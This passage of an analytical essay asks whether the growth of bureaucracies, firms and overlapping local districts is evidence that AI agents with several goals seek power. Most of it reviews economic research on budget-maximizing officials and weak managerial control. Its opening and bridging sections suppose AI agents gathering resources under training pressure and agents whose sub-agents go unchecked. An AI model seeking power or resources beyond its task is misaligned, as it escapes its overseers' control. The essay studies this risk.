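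This uncertainty shrinks an effect that was already small. Suppose someone thinks an AI agent with several goals has a 60 percent chance of seeking power because of them if the mechanism is real in organizations, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Suppose also that they treat growth as evidence about AI agents only through what it shows about organizations. Before seeing any growth, they put the agent's overall chance at 50 percent. One growing organization raises that to 50.6 percent if c is 0.8, or to 57 percent if c is 0.1. Even certainty that the mechanism is real in organizations would raise it only to 60 percent.

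Another problem is that most people who have an opinion about AI already knew that governments and universities tend to grow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the information in an argument from analogy is usually part of what people already knew. If knowing about this growth has already shaped their opinion, they shouldn't count it again.

An analogy may still give a good reason to investigate a hypothesis. Charles Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and went on to see how much the hypothesis could explain. The growth of organizations can likewise give a reason to investigate whether AI agents with several goals seek power.

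### If the other causes also affect AI

Even if sceptics about the precedent are right that loose oversight, ambitious officials and survival explain almost all the growth, some of these causes may have counterparts in AI. Training selection might favor agents that gather resources, and an agent that delegates work to other agents may be unable to check what they do.

The high value of c would then be a reason for concern. With c at 0.8, about 80 of every 100 organizations expand without the plural-goal mechanism, which would add only 10 more. If AI agents were under similar pressures, the sceptic would have shown that those pressures matter more than the number of goals. Grace also lists the accidental effects of training as a reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals, and that reason applies however many goals a system has.

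This is a good reply, and in one respect it is stronger than the original inference. Researchers can study whether loose oversight leads to larger budgets in organizations, so the reply has a better chance of meeting Bartha's demand for a clear connection. But its defenders must show for each cause that something similar operates in AI. They also cannot carry over the figure for c, because the pressures on an AI agent may be much weaker or much stronger.

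The reply also leads to a different worry, because an agent with a single goal would face the same pressures. Giving agents fewer goals would therefore not protect anyone, but changing what training rewards or who checks the agents' work might. Some of the causes that make up c, such as rising demand, don't involve seeking resources.

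## Whether officials gain from larger budgets

The best-known of the other explanations for an agency's growth is probably that ambitious officials expand it for their own gain, however many missions it has. An AI agent with no salary or rank would not have this reason to expand. But the explanation works only if officials do gain from larger budgets and can get the budgets they want.

### The Admiralty's clerks

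In a satirical essay in *The Economist* in 1955, the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued that the number of officials rises whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears. His main example was the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
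| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson's explanation starts with an official who feels overworked. He could share the job with a colleague, but the colleague would then be a rival for promotion, so he asks for two subordinates instead. The subordinates send each other drafts to comment on, and soon everyone is busy.

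The figures rule out one simple explanation, that the Admiralty's staff grew because the fleet did, but they can't show that anyone wanted subordinates. A navy that was adding submarines, aircraft and wireless may have needed more planning for each ship. With only two dates, we also can't tell steady growth from a wartime expansion that nobody fully reversed. And Parkinson chose the department and the dates, presumably because the figures were striking.

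### Niskanen's bureau

Parkinson also didn't explain why anyone would pay for the extra clerks. The economist William Niskanen offered an explanation in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In his model, officials try to make their agency's total budget as large as possible because their salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. The agency also has bargaining power, because it offers the legislature a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, and only the agency knows what the output costs.

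Suppose an agency inspects bridges, and each inspection costs $60,000. The legislature values Q inspections at a total of 100Q − Q² thousand dollars, so each extra inspection is worth a little less than the one before.

1. The efficient number is 20. At that point one more inspection is worth about 100 − 2Q = 60, which is just what it costs. The 20 inspections cost 1,200 and are worth 1,600, so the public gains 400.
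2. If the only alternative is no inspections at all, the legislature will pay anything up to their full value. The largest budget it will approve for Q inspections is therefore 100Q − Q².
3. That budget would be largest, at 2,500, with 50 inspections. But 50 inspections cost 3,000, so the agency couldn't deliver them.
4. The official settles for the largest number the agency can pay for, which is 40. They cost 2,400 and are worth 2,400.
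5. If the legislature asks for only 20, the official claims that 20 would cost more than 1,600. Nobody in the legislature can check, so it accepts the 40.

The agency spends its whole budget on inspecting bridges and has no idle staff. The loss comes from the last 20 inspections, which cost 1,200 and are worth only 800. If an inspection cost 40 instead of 60, the agency could afford the 50 inspections that bring in the most money. It would then receive 2,500, spend 2,000 on inspections and have 500 left for unnecessary staff or better offices.

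Niskanen's own example, in which costs rise with output, gives a similar result. A competitive industry would supply 100 units for a total of 10,000, while a bureau would supply about 167 units for 19,444.

The model can explain why a budget is twice as large as it should be, but that doesn't explain why the budget grows. Suppose the bridges age and the value of Q inspections rises to 120Q − Q². The efficient number of inspections goes from 20 to 30, and the number the agency supplies goes from 40 to 60. Niskanen writes that a bureau with constant costs will grow at twice the rate of a competitive industry. This is true if we count inspections, since the agency adds 20 where an efficient supplier would add 10, but in percentage terms both grow by half. An observer who saw only the agency's growth rate couldn't tell whether the official wanted a larger budget.

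Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, makes the same point in general terms. Budget maximization is a theory of the level of government spending, so it helps to explain growth only if officials become more powerful over time. Suppose the bridge agency, with inspections costing 60, went from complete legislative control to none over twenty years. Its budget would double relative to the level implied by demand. This is about 3.5 percent of extra growth a year, and the extra growth would stop once the official had nothing more to gain.

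### A legislature that bargains

In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) accept that officials want larger budgets, which many critics have questioned, but they dispute how officials are assumed to bargain with the legislature. They find it odd to assume that the legislature tells the official the most it would pay for every level of service and then lets the official choose. Legislatures make the final decision on budgets, and they have their own reasons to want a good deal.

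Niskanen answered this later in his book. Legislators who especially want a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and the committee then gives the full legislature a choice between a large budget and nothing. But then the committee has the power, and it isn't clear why the official should get the blame. Miller and Moe add that studies of budgeting describe appropriations committees as frugal, so committees that want more services may not be typical.

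In their own model, the committee wants what the legislature as a whole wants, and it pays a flat price per inspection. How many inspections it buys depends on who reveals information first. If the committee first reveals how many it would buy at each price, the official can choose the price that brings in the most money. If the committee keeps this to itself, the official must first state how many inspections the agency would supply at each price. An official who wants the largest budget will then offer as many as each price can cover, which reveals the true cost.

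Applied to the bridge agency, their rules give these results:

| | Efficient | Niskanen's model | Committee reveals its demand | Committee conceals its demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, at a cost of 60 each | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Budget | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Inspections, at a cost of 40 each | 30 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Budget | 1,200 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,200 |

When inspections cost 60, the excess disappears under either arrangement. When they cost 40 and the committee has revealed its demand, the official claims that they cost 50. The committee buys 25 inspections at that price, and the agency wastes the extra 250. The public gets too few inspections rather than too many.

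The official is equally greedy in every column, so greed alone can't explain a bloated agency. Miller and Moe conclude that the legislature is mostly to blame for oversized government. They admit that their committee is idealized too. A real committee would struggle to hide what it wants from an agency that can look up what the committee bought last year.

The size of the agency also depends on what happens if the legislature refuses its offer. Niskanen assumed that a refusal leaves nothing. If a refusal instead leaves a basic service of 10 inspections costing 600, the legislature still gets a service worth 300 more than it costs. The official must then offer a net gain of at least 300, and can get at most 30 inspections for 1,800. If a refusal leaves last year's budget in place, and that budget paid for the efficient 20 inspections, the official can't get any increase.

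Local votes on school spending come closer to Niskanen's assumptions. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) studies referendums in which someone such as a school superintendent sets the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal think the budget-maximizing assumption fits these officials particularly well. Miller and Moe also think school votes are probably the most realistic application of the model, because a large electorate can't bargain.

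### A test from the demand for public services

In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire tested the model with existing estimates of the demand for public services. The bridge agency's potential budget peaks at 50 inspections. The legislature would pay only 2,400 for 60 inspections, less than it would pay for 50, so an official who wanted a larger budget would never supply that many.

Economists can look for this mistake by estimating the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in the price paid per unit. If the elasticity is below one, the agency could get a larger budget by doing less. The bridge agency's elasticity is 1.5 at 40 inspections and about 0.67 at 60.

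According to Conybeare, McGuire found 19 elasticities in three studies, and only 6 of them were above one. The exceptions in this literature include state spending on education and hospitals. Taken at face value, the other estimates mean that most agencies supply more than would maximize their budgets. These agencies may well be large, but the reason can't be that their heads are maximizing the budget.

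Most of the estimates come from local government. McGuire thought that funders there know more about the agencies they fund, and have more control over them, than Congress does with a federal bureau. The test also can't separate the two parts of the model, because an elasticity below one might mean either that officials don't want the largest possible budget or that they want it and someone stops them. Conybeare leans toward the second explanation, in which funders push weak agencies to supply more than they would choose to.

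In 1975, Niskanen did his own test, using cases where the government had merged bureaus. Some merged bureaus got larger budgets than their parts would have had separately, which he took as a sign that size brings power. But a government might merge two bureaus because it plans to spend more on their work, and the larger budget would then have nothing to do with bargaining.

### What a growing agency pays its staff

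If officials seek growth to raise their pay, people in growing agencies should earn more. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this for American federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its salaries.

Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, describe the test in more detail. They took a sample of 15,000 employees across 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985. After allowing for differences between the employees, they estimated how much pay had changed in each agency and compared this with the change in its number of staff. Only one of their many tests showed a significant positive effect. In that test, an agency that doubled in size would have raised its salaries by only 4.4 percent relative to one that didn't grow. The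 effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

The civil service rules explain why. Congress usually raised pay by the same percentage for everyone on the national scale, whichever agency they worked for. Promotion depended heavily on seniority, and agencies could fill senior posts from outside, so a new post wouldn't necessarily go to someone already there. By contrast, there is evidence that pay in large private firms rises as the firm grows.

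Johnson and Libecap also checked whether federal employees gain when the whole government grows. Between 1949 and 1990, the number of employees on the main pay scale rose by 83 percent, but pay increases didn't follow the growth in staff. Over the same period, state and local government employment grew by 292 percent and federal employment by only 63 percent, but federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times state and local pay. If growth raised pay, state and local employees should have caught up.

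Federal employees pursued their own interests in other ways. Their unions lobbied Congress on pay and job security, and supervisors reclassified jobs at higher grades than the work justified. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this grade inflation gave the typical employee 3 percent more pay between 1980 and 1985 than Congress had authorized. That is more than half of what an employee could have hoped to gain from an agency that doubled in size, and it did not require the agency to grow.

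The main weakness of this evidence is that Niskanen's model is about the person who negotiates the budget, and most of the 15,000 never did. In *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994), the same economists warn against treating the bureaucracy as a single entity, because political appointees, senior career officials and ordinary staff have different incentives. A clerk whose pay doesn't depend on the agency's size has little reason to promote its growth, but the agency's head may want growth for rewards other than pay.

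Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* accepts that growth may do little for officials' salaries, but suggests two other ways they could benefit. Officials care about status, which gives them a reason to want a powerful agency, and intrusive regulation makes their experience more valuable to future employers. Both suggestions are plausible, especially for senior officials. However, they concern growth in an agency's legal authority, and a regulator could gain a great deal of authority without a much larger budget.

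### Which money an official wants

Even an official who wants resources may not want the largest total budget. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman imagines two bureaucrats. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties, so most people would rather be in his position.

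Niskanen had already made a similar change in a 1975 article, where he replaced the total budget with the discretionary budget. Wikisum's *Niskanen*, a set of student notes on the article, defines the discretionary budget as the difference between what the legislature provides and what the output costs to produce.

Suppose the official at the bridge agency keeps all the bargaining power of the 1971 model but now wants the largest surplus. The surplus is (100Q − Q²) − 60Q, or 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 inspections. The agency therefore supplies the efficient number and charges 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. Its budget is a third larger than it should be, rather than twice as large. An official who cared about both the total budget and the surplus would end up with a budget between 1,600 and 2,400.

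In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy divided an agency's budget into parts that benefit different people. The core budget pays for the agency's own staff and running costs. Other money goes to contractors, benefit recipients or other public bodies. A senior official in a department that mainly sends out pension checks gains very little when the checks get bigger. An official who campaigns for a larger budget also has to put in the effort, but shares the rewards with everyone in the agency.

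Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. In his account, they would rather belong to a small, expert group close to ministers than manage thousands of people doing routine work. Their strategy, which he called bureau-shaping, can mean handing routine work and its budget to a separate agency or a contractor. His officials are as self-interested as Niskanen's, but they may gain by making their own departments smaller.

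Bureau-shaping convincingly explains what some senior officials want. But it makes the self-interest theory harder to test, because self-interest could now explain an agency that grows, one that shrinks and one that gives half its work away. To predict which will happen, we would have to know which parts of the budget the official benefits from.

### What officials say they want

Officials' own answers are another source of evidence about whether they want larger budgets. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top level of American federal managers, with those of the public. The executives wanted less spending than the public in most broad areas, including those their own departments were responsible for.

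The survey covered 15 programs in 1996 and 1997, according to Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers. The executives favored more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, the federal pension system, 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

This is evidence against the view that officials always want more money, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Officials can want less spending than the public does and still want a larger budget. Members of the public may not know what the government already spends, and they don't have to pay for the increases they favor in a survey. By Dunleavy's reasoning, Social Security is also a poor test of self-interest, because nearly all the money goes to pensioners and an increase would do little for a manager's staff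 or rank. And an executive who tells an interviewer that spending is high enough may still push for more when the department's own budget is under discussion.

Some evidence suggests that officials judge their own department's spending more leniently than other officials do. In 1988 *Government Executive* surveyed its subscribers about the military buildup under President Reagan. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that 73 percent of officials outside the Pentagon thought the buildup had led to "a lot" of waste, compared with 52 percent of the Pentagon's civilians and 33 percent of military officers. This pattern could also arise if the officers sincerely believed in the buildup and had nothing to gain from it.

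Studies of state and local officials also give mixed results. Johnson and Libecap cite a survey of Michigan voters in which state employees and the general electorate both wanted state spending to fall. But state and local employees wanted a small increase in local spending, while private-sector voters wanted a cut. In the 1984 and 1986 elections, state and local employees were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to vote than similar private-sector workers, while federal employees were not significantly more likely to. If public employees vote for growth at any level of government, it is probably the local level.

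Agency heads are closer to the people Niskanen had in mind. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004) used surveys from 1964 to 1998 to place American state agency heads on a scale from minimizers to maximizers, according to how much growth they wanted for their own agencies and for state government as a whole. Their preferences varied too much for a single assumption about what agency heads want to describe them all.

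Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, found that state agency heads with a broad concern for the public interest, and those who cared about accountability and openness, tended to want less growth. This resembles Thorstad's point about the bank robbery, since people who care about more than their own agency have a reason not to ask for everything it could use. But some agency heads may have described themselves flatteringly, since they know that concern for the public sounds better than ambition.

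### How much growth the motive explains

Officials' ambition probably explains only a small part of long-run growth. Even in Niskanen's model, it only roughly doubles the bridge agency's budget, once. The increase is a third if officials want a surplus, and there may be none if the legislature bargains well. Tests of the motive are mostly unfavorable, although they are old and none involved observing agency heads negotiate their budgets. Ambition may matter more in some places, such as school districts where officials write the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it.

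This weakens part of the sceptical case, because anyone who dismisses the growth of agencies as empire-building by self-interested officials is relying on a theory with poor support. But the sceptic has other explanations for growth, so the case is weakened less than it may seem. Suppose that demand alone gives an organization a 0.6 chance of growing over ten years, and that ambitious officials add an independent 0.5 chance. The chance of growth without any plural-goal mechanism is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. As before, observing one growing organization raises a 50 percent belief in the mechanism to 53 percent. If officials' ambition has no effect, the chance of growth without the mechanism falls to 0.6, and the same observation raises the belief to 57 percent.

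The surveys also weaken the case for using organizations as a precedent for AI agents. Niskanen expected public-spirited officials to maximize their budgets too, because money helps them make the changes they believe in. This is close to the claim that organizations seek resources to serve their missions, since someone inside the organization has to seek them. If many agency heads don't want larger budgets, and those most concerned with the public interest tend to want less growth, it is harder to believe that agencies grow because their missions make the people in charge want more.

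## Weak control of managers, and what several missions add

Even a manager who badly wants a larger organization needs either permission to expand or overseers who can't tell what is going on. The studies of federal pay and of agency heads' opinions were about what officials want, rather than what weak control lets them do. Weak control could make organizations grow whatever their missions are, and having several missions could be one cause of weak control. If so, universities would grow because nobody can supervise them properly, and their growth would be weak evidence about how having several goals affects an AI agent.

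### The cost of delegating

The standard account, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), divides the cost of the principal-agent problem into three parts. (The principal is the person who delegates, and the agent here is the person acting for the principal, not software.) The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits and rules as well as observation. The agent may spend money on guarantees of good behavior, called bonding. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those best for the principal, and the resulting loss is called the residual loss.

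Suppose a city's parks director spends $1 million a year on things the city doesn't want. An auditor who costs $200,000 would reduce the waste to $300,000, so the city's total loss would fall to $500,000. A second auditor, also costing $200,000, would reduce the waste only to $200,000, so the total loss would rise to $600,000. A sensible city therefore hires one auditor and accepts $300,000 of waste. Some managerial discretion will survive even in a well-run organization, because removing all of it would cost more than it saved.

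In this account, the director doesn't have to spend the $300,000 on expansion. Jensen and Meckling begin their paper with Adam Smith's complaint that "negligence and profusion" prevail when directors manage other people's money. Profusion, or lavish spending, might make a company grow, but negligence would more likely leave it the same size.

Their theory covers universities, cooperatives and government bureaus as well as companies. They also warn against treating any of these as a person with motives. In their view, the behavior of a firm, like that of the wheat market, results from many people's conflicting aims. This is a problem for the claim that a university sought money because money serves its missions. The president, the deans and the legislature each had their own aims, and the growth may match none of them.

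### Spare cash

Jensen (1986) argues in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers have an incentive to make their firms too large, because growth gives them more resources to control and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers more with promotions than with yearly bonuses, so they need a supply of new posts. The federal civil service lacked at least the pay incentive, since pay there hardly depended on an agency's growth.

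The temptation is greatest when a firm has free cash flow, the cash left over after it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a company takes in $100 million and has good projects for only $60 million. It could return the other $40 million to shareholders. If its managers instead put the money into projects worth 75 cents for each dollar spent, the company ends up with $30 million more in assets and the shareholders are $10 million worse off. Managers who keep the cash also avoid having to ask investors for money later and answer questions about their plans.

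Jensen's remedy is debt. Managers can promise higher dividends and then cut them, but a lender who doesn't get paid can take the company to bankruptcy court. Investors seem to like the commitment. In the studies Jensen cites, share prices rose by 21.9 percent over two days when companies exchanged new debt for their common stock, and fell by 9.9 percent when companies did the reverse.

His main case is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Demand for oil was falling, so the industry needed to shrink, but it kept spending heavily on exploration. Estimates of what each dollar of that spending produced ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. When oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, their share prices tended to fall, whereas other industrial firms'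 share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment.

This is good evidence that oil companies overinvested, but weaker evidence about why. Their managers may have expected oil prices to keep rising, as many people once did, and share prices reflect what investors think of a decision, not why managers made it. Jensen also picked an industry that fits his theory unusually well, because it had a lot of cash and few good uses for it. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, Jensen (1993) later argued more broadly that companies' internal controls had dealt badly with slow growth and the need to downsize.

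### The quiet life

To learn what managers generally do with more discretion, a researcher needs a change that loosens control over many firms at once, for reasons unrelated to each firm's performance. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, found such a change in American takeover law. Managers often lose their jobs after a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires their company against their wishes. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made these takeovers harder to finance by blocking certain deals between the buyer and the target for three to five years unless the target's board agreed in advance.

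The laws applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Delaware's law, passed in 1988, protected the managers of a New York factory if the firm that owned it was incorporated in Delaware, but not if the firm was incorporated in California. Two such factories faced the same local economy, so a change at only the first probably came from the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan made comparisons of this kind with 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

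If managers want empires, the protected ones should have built or bought more plants. They did the opposite. In a typical year nearly 7 percent of plants were new to their firm, which had either built or bought them, and the laws lowered that share by about 2 percentage points. The yearly chance that a firm would close or sell any given plant also fell by about 2 points, from 9 percent. The two changes roughly canceled out, and no measure of the firms' size changed significantly:

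| Measure of firm size | Estimated change | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | −0.7% | −3.8% to +2.4% |
| Employment | −0.8% | −4.5% to +2.9% |
| Output | −1.1% | −5.0% to +2.8% |
| Capital stock | +2.2% | −2.3% to +6.7% |

The ranges are consistent with a little growth, especially in capital, but not with an expansion as large as the doubling of a university. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the typical manager with more freedom prefers a quiet life. Such a manager avoids closing plants, which would mean facing the union, and opening them, which would mean learning a new business, and pays generously to avoid conflict with workers. The only sign of empire building was at head offices and similar sites, where employment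 rose by roughly 8 to 11 percent.

The design is strong but imperfect. Companies that feared a takeover often lobbied for these laws. Arizona's was called the "Greyhound Bill" because Greyhound's executives practically wrote it. Still, a single company's trouble shouldn't affect the average much. Firms also added plants at an unusually high rate in the year before a law passed, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal, but the rate afterwards was still about 1.5 points below its earlier level.

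An average can also hide a minority of empire builders. An earlier study of acquisitions found that investors disliked them most when the buyer's managers owned little of the company. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that studies of acquisitions oversample managers who like acquiring things. Timing may matter too. In *Corporate Governance over the Business Cycle*, Philippon (2003) found that badly governed firms respond more strongly than others to swings in the economy. Philippon explains this with a model in which managers tend to overinvest and shareholders tolerate it in good times. That would produce bursts of expansion rather than decades of steady growth.

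Managers who prefer a quiet life could still make a public agency grow. A company's managers decide both what to open and what to close, and managers protected from takeovers did less of both. In an agency, the legislature often decides what to open. Suppose it creates five programs a year, and the agency's managers used to close five old ones. If looser control lets them avoid the two hardest closures, the agency gains two programs a year, or twenty in a decade, though nobody in it wanted to expand. This is a conjecture, since the takeover study covers only manufacturers, but it would explain growth without assuming that managers' ambition or the agency's several missions created a drive for resources.

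### Jobs with several tasks

Having several missions might weaken control of managers because some kinds of work are harder to judge than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. Their main example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and clear writing.

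Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, split evenly between teaching tested skills and encouraging curiosity. Suppose pupils need both, so the value of the week is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, or 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus for test scores led the teacher to work 50 hours, all on tested skills, the value would fall to 50 × 0 = 0. These numbers are invented and extreme, but Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some tasks exist. In their model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for attention.

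This result explains why a university or a city government might pay its managers almost the same whatever their results. Those managers aren't necessarily free to do as they like. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also direct effort by forbidding other activities, and should rely on this most when performance is hard to measure. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission run some personal errands during the day, because the salesperson loses commission by doing so. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage loses no pay by running errands, so the employer restricts outside activities more tightly. An organization with several missions may therefore combine weak incentives with strict rules, and strict rules about spending or hiring would make it harder to grow.

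The theory also suggests one way that several missions could cause growth. A university's trustees can count students, buildings and dollars much more easily than they can judge research or teaching quality. If they reward the president for what they can count, against Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, they will get more of all three. But the cause is unequal measurement, which can also be a problem with a single mission. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory example, a worker makes only one product, and a piece rate still encourages quantity at the expense of quality.

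### Several masters

Different people also often want different things from a public agency. *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013) gives police forces and utilities as examples of organizations that can't meet all the goals their principals set, because the goals conflict. *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (Dixit, 2002) reviews incentive theory with such organizations in mind.

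Suppose an official divides her time between a school and a clinic. The education committee offers her $10 for each hour at the school, and the health committee offers $10 for each hour at the clinic. To get more of her time, each committee then fines her $6 for every hour she spends on the other's work. She now gains only $4 an hour at either place, so her overall incentive to work is weak, even though each committee thinks it is offering a strong one. Real committees use praise, threats and budget cuts rather than hourly payments.

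In Dixit's own model of this problem, adding masters weakens an official's incentives. Four masters who don't cooperate have the same effect as one master whose official dislikes risk four times as much. Rewards that depend on results also depend on luck, so an official who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept them, which makes strong rewards expensive. In the simplest case, if a single master would offer her half of each dollar she gained for it, the four would in effect offer a fifth.

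That weakness isn't inevitable. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a monitoring scheme that, under certain assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, lets several principals coordinate and makes the agent treat different tasks as complements rather than substitutes. Committees could also simply agree on a budget.

Jensen made the best-known argument that having many objectives frees managers from control, in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued against the idea that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, including customers, employees and the local community. If nobody tells managers how to trade off these interests, he argued, nobody can judge whether they have done well. A college president, for example, could defend opening a clinic because it improves health, or closing it because that protects teaching.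 Because the president can justify any decision this way, nobody can hold them accountable, and they can pursue private aims. Jensen thought companies should have a single measure of success, their long-run market value.

He was right that a list of goals is not a standard by itself. But the problem is that the list doesn't say how to trade one goal against another, and a principal can specify that. If a college's trustees say that one more graduate is worth forty clinic visits, they can use that rate to judge any budget. They could also set a minimum for each goal and check whether it was met. A college with three missions and three minimums may be easier to hold to account than a foundation whose only mission is to improve society.

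So having several missions can loosen control but does not always, and looser control leads to growth only if someone uses it to grow. Most of the managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied apparently did not. If looser control is the only effect of having several missions, we should expect some of these organizations to expand and others to become comfortable and slow.

### One government or several

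The most useful comparison of single-purpose and multi-purpose organizations comes from American local government. Besides cities and counties, the United States has thousands of districts that each run one service, such as schools, fire protection, parks or libraries, and many can levy their own taxes. A household may live in half a dozen of them. In *Piling On*, Berry (2008) compared 2,910 counties to see whether residents pay more where more of these districts overlap.

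Berry found that local governments do raise more money where more of them overlap. He measured overlap as the number of overlapping taxing bodies for each municipality in the county. After allowing for income, population, education, politics and other differences between counties, he found that local governments in a county with four raise $137 to $402 more per resident than in a county with one, depending on the statistical model. That is roughly 10 to 25 percent of what the median county raises. The Metropolitan Planning Council's *In local government, sometimes less is more* gives a smaller example from Carol Stream, a suburb of Chicago. The tax on a home of median value there is $831.81 higher in an area with 15 units of local government than in a nearby area with 12.

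The extra money doesn't seem to buy a wider range of services. The average county spends money in 21 of 37 categories, and counties with more overlap don't spend in more categories. They spend more on the services that nearly every county provides. They also spend more on day-to-day operations, so new buildings can't explain the extra spending.

Berry explains this by comparing the districts to boats fishing in the same lake, because each draws on the same taxpayers and takes little account of what the others take. The people who care most about a service are also the most likely to vote in the district's elections, where turnout of 2 to 5 percent is not unusual. In California school district elections, members of teachers' unions were two to seven times more likely to vote than other registered voters. In a general-purpose government, by contrast, people who want better parks have to compete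 for money with people who want better roads.

Berry's results suggest that a city with six missions takes less money than six districts with one mission each, because the city's missions limit one another. If each mission simply added to what an organization takes, the city and the six districts would take about the same amount. The closest AI parallel would compare one agent that has six goals with six agents that have one goal each and share a budget. On this evidence, the six agents would be the greater worry.

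Berry's figures measure how much revenue local governments raised in 2002, not how fast any of them grew. They also don't compare a city with the same city with five fewer missions, which is the comparison the inference about AI agents needs. The districts differ from cities in who controls them as well as in how many purposes they have. In a chapter of his 2009 book, *Imperfect Union*, Berry found that counties with strong party organizations largely avoid the overspending, because a party that runs candidates for every board is held responsible for the total tax bill. Differences in control therefore seem to explain much of the overspending, since stronger coordination can remove most of it without changing the number of missions or districts.

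That finding also complicates Jensen's argument. Here, the bodies that overspend are those with one clear purpose, because a small group of enthusiasts can capture them.

### Which came first

Berry tested whether the causation might run the other way, with people who want to spend more creating more overlapping districts. Differences between states explain nearly three-quarters of the variation in overlap, largely because some states' laws make new districts easier to create. General laws in Louisiana authorize one type of district, while those in Illinois authorize 29. Overlap's effect on spending remained when he used only the differences in overlap that such laws predict, and also when he predicted each county's overlap from its level in 1972. These tests make reverse causation less likely but can't rule it out, since a taste for public spending can last thirty years and may also shape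 a state's laws.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem for simple comparisons of large organizations with small ones, because legislatures like to give new work to agencies that already have the lawyers, accountants and local offices to do it. Imagine ten agencies, each with one mission and a budget of $100 million. Over ten years, rising demand doubles the budgets of five. The legislature then gives each of those five part of a small new program that has to run in every county. A researcher who compares the agencies the next year will find that every agency with two missions has at least $200 million and every agency with one mission has $100 million. It will look as if a second mission doubles an agency's budget, although the budgets doubled before the agencies got their second mission.

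Following agencies over time helps, but it isn't enough, because a new mission usually comes with money. If a legislature moves a $20 million program into an agency, the agency's budget rises by $20 million even if everyone at the agency opposed the move.

Oil companies clearly grew rich before they diversified, and new lines of business gave them somewhere to put the money. Once they had more cash than they could use, Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, while Exxon bought a maker of electrical equipment and an office equipment company. Jensen ranks the industry's purchases of this kind among the least successful of the decade, partly because of bad luck and partly because oil managers knew little about other businesses. Weak control of managers doesn't usually lead to diversification on its own. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no increase in diversification among the firms that the takeover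 laws protected.

The direction of causation is at least as hard to establish for charities. If a donor pays a food bank to start a job-training program, the food bank gains a second mission and a larger budget at the same time. The food bank may have sought out the donor because it wanted to grow, or the donor may have chosen the food bank because it was already large and well run. We can't tell which happened from a survey that records only the food bank's missions and income.

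### Agencies that turned work away

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that officials often don't welcome new missions, even though these bring money, staff and legal authority. Officials who wanted every resource they could get would welcome them. Wilson's best-known case is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under J. Edgar Hoover, who for years kept it out of drug enforcement. Drug cases would have exposed his agents to bribery and put the bureau's reputation at risk. Hoover was also slow to take on organized crime. The attorney general didn't give the FBI authority over drug cases until 1982, ten years after Hoover died.

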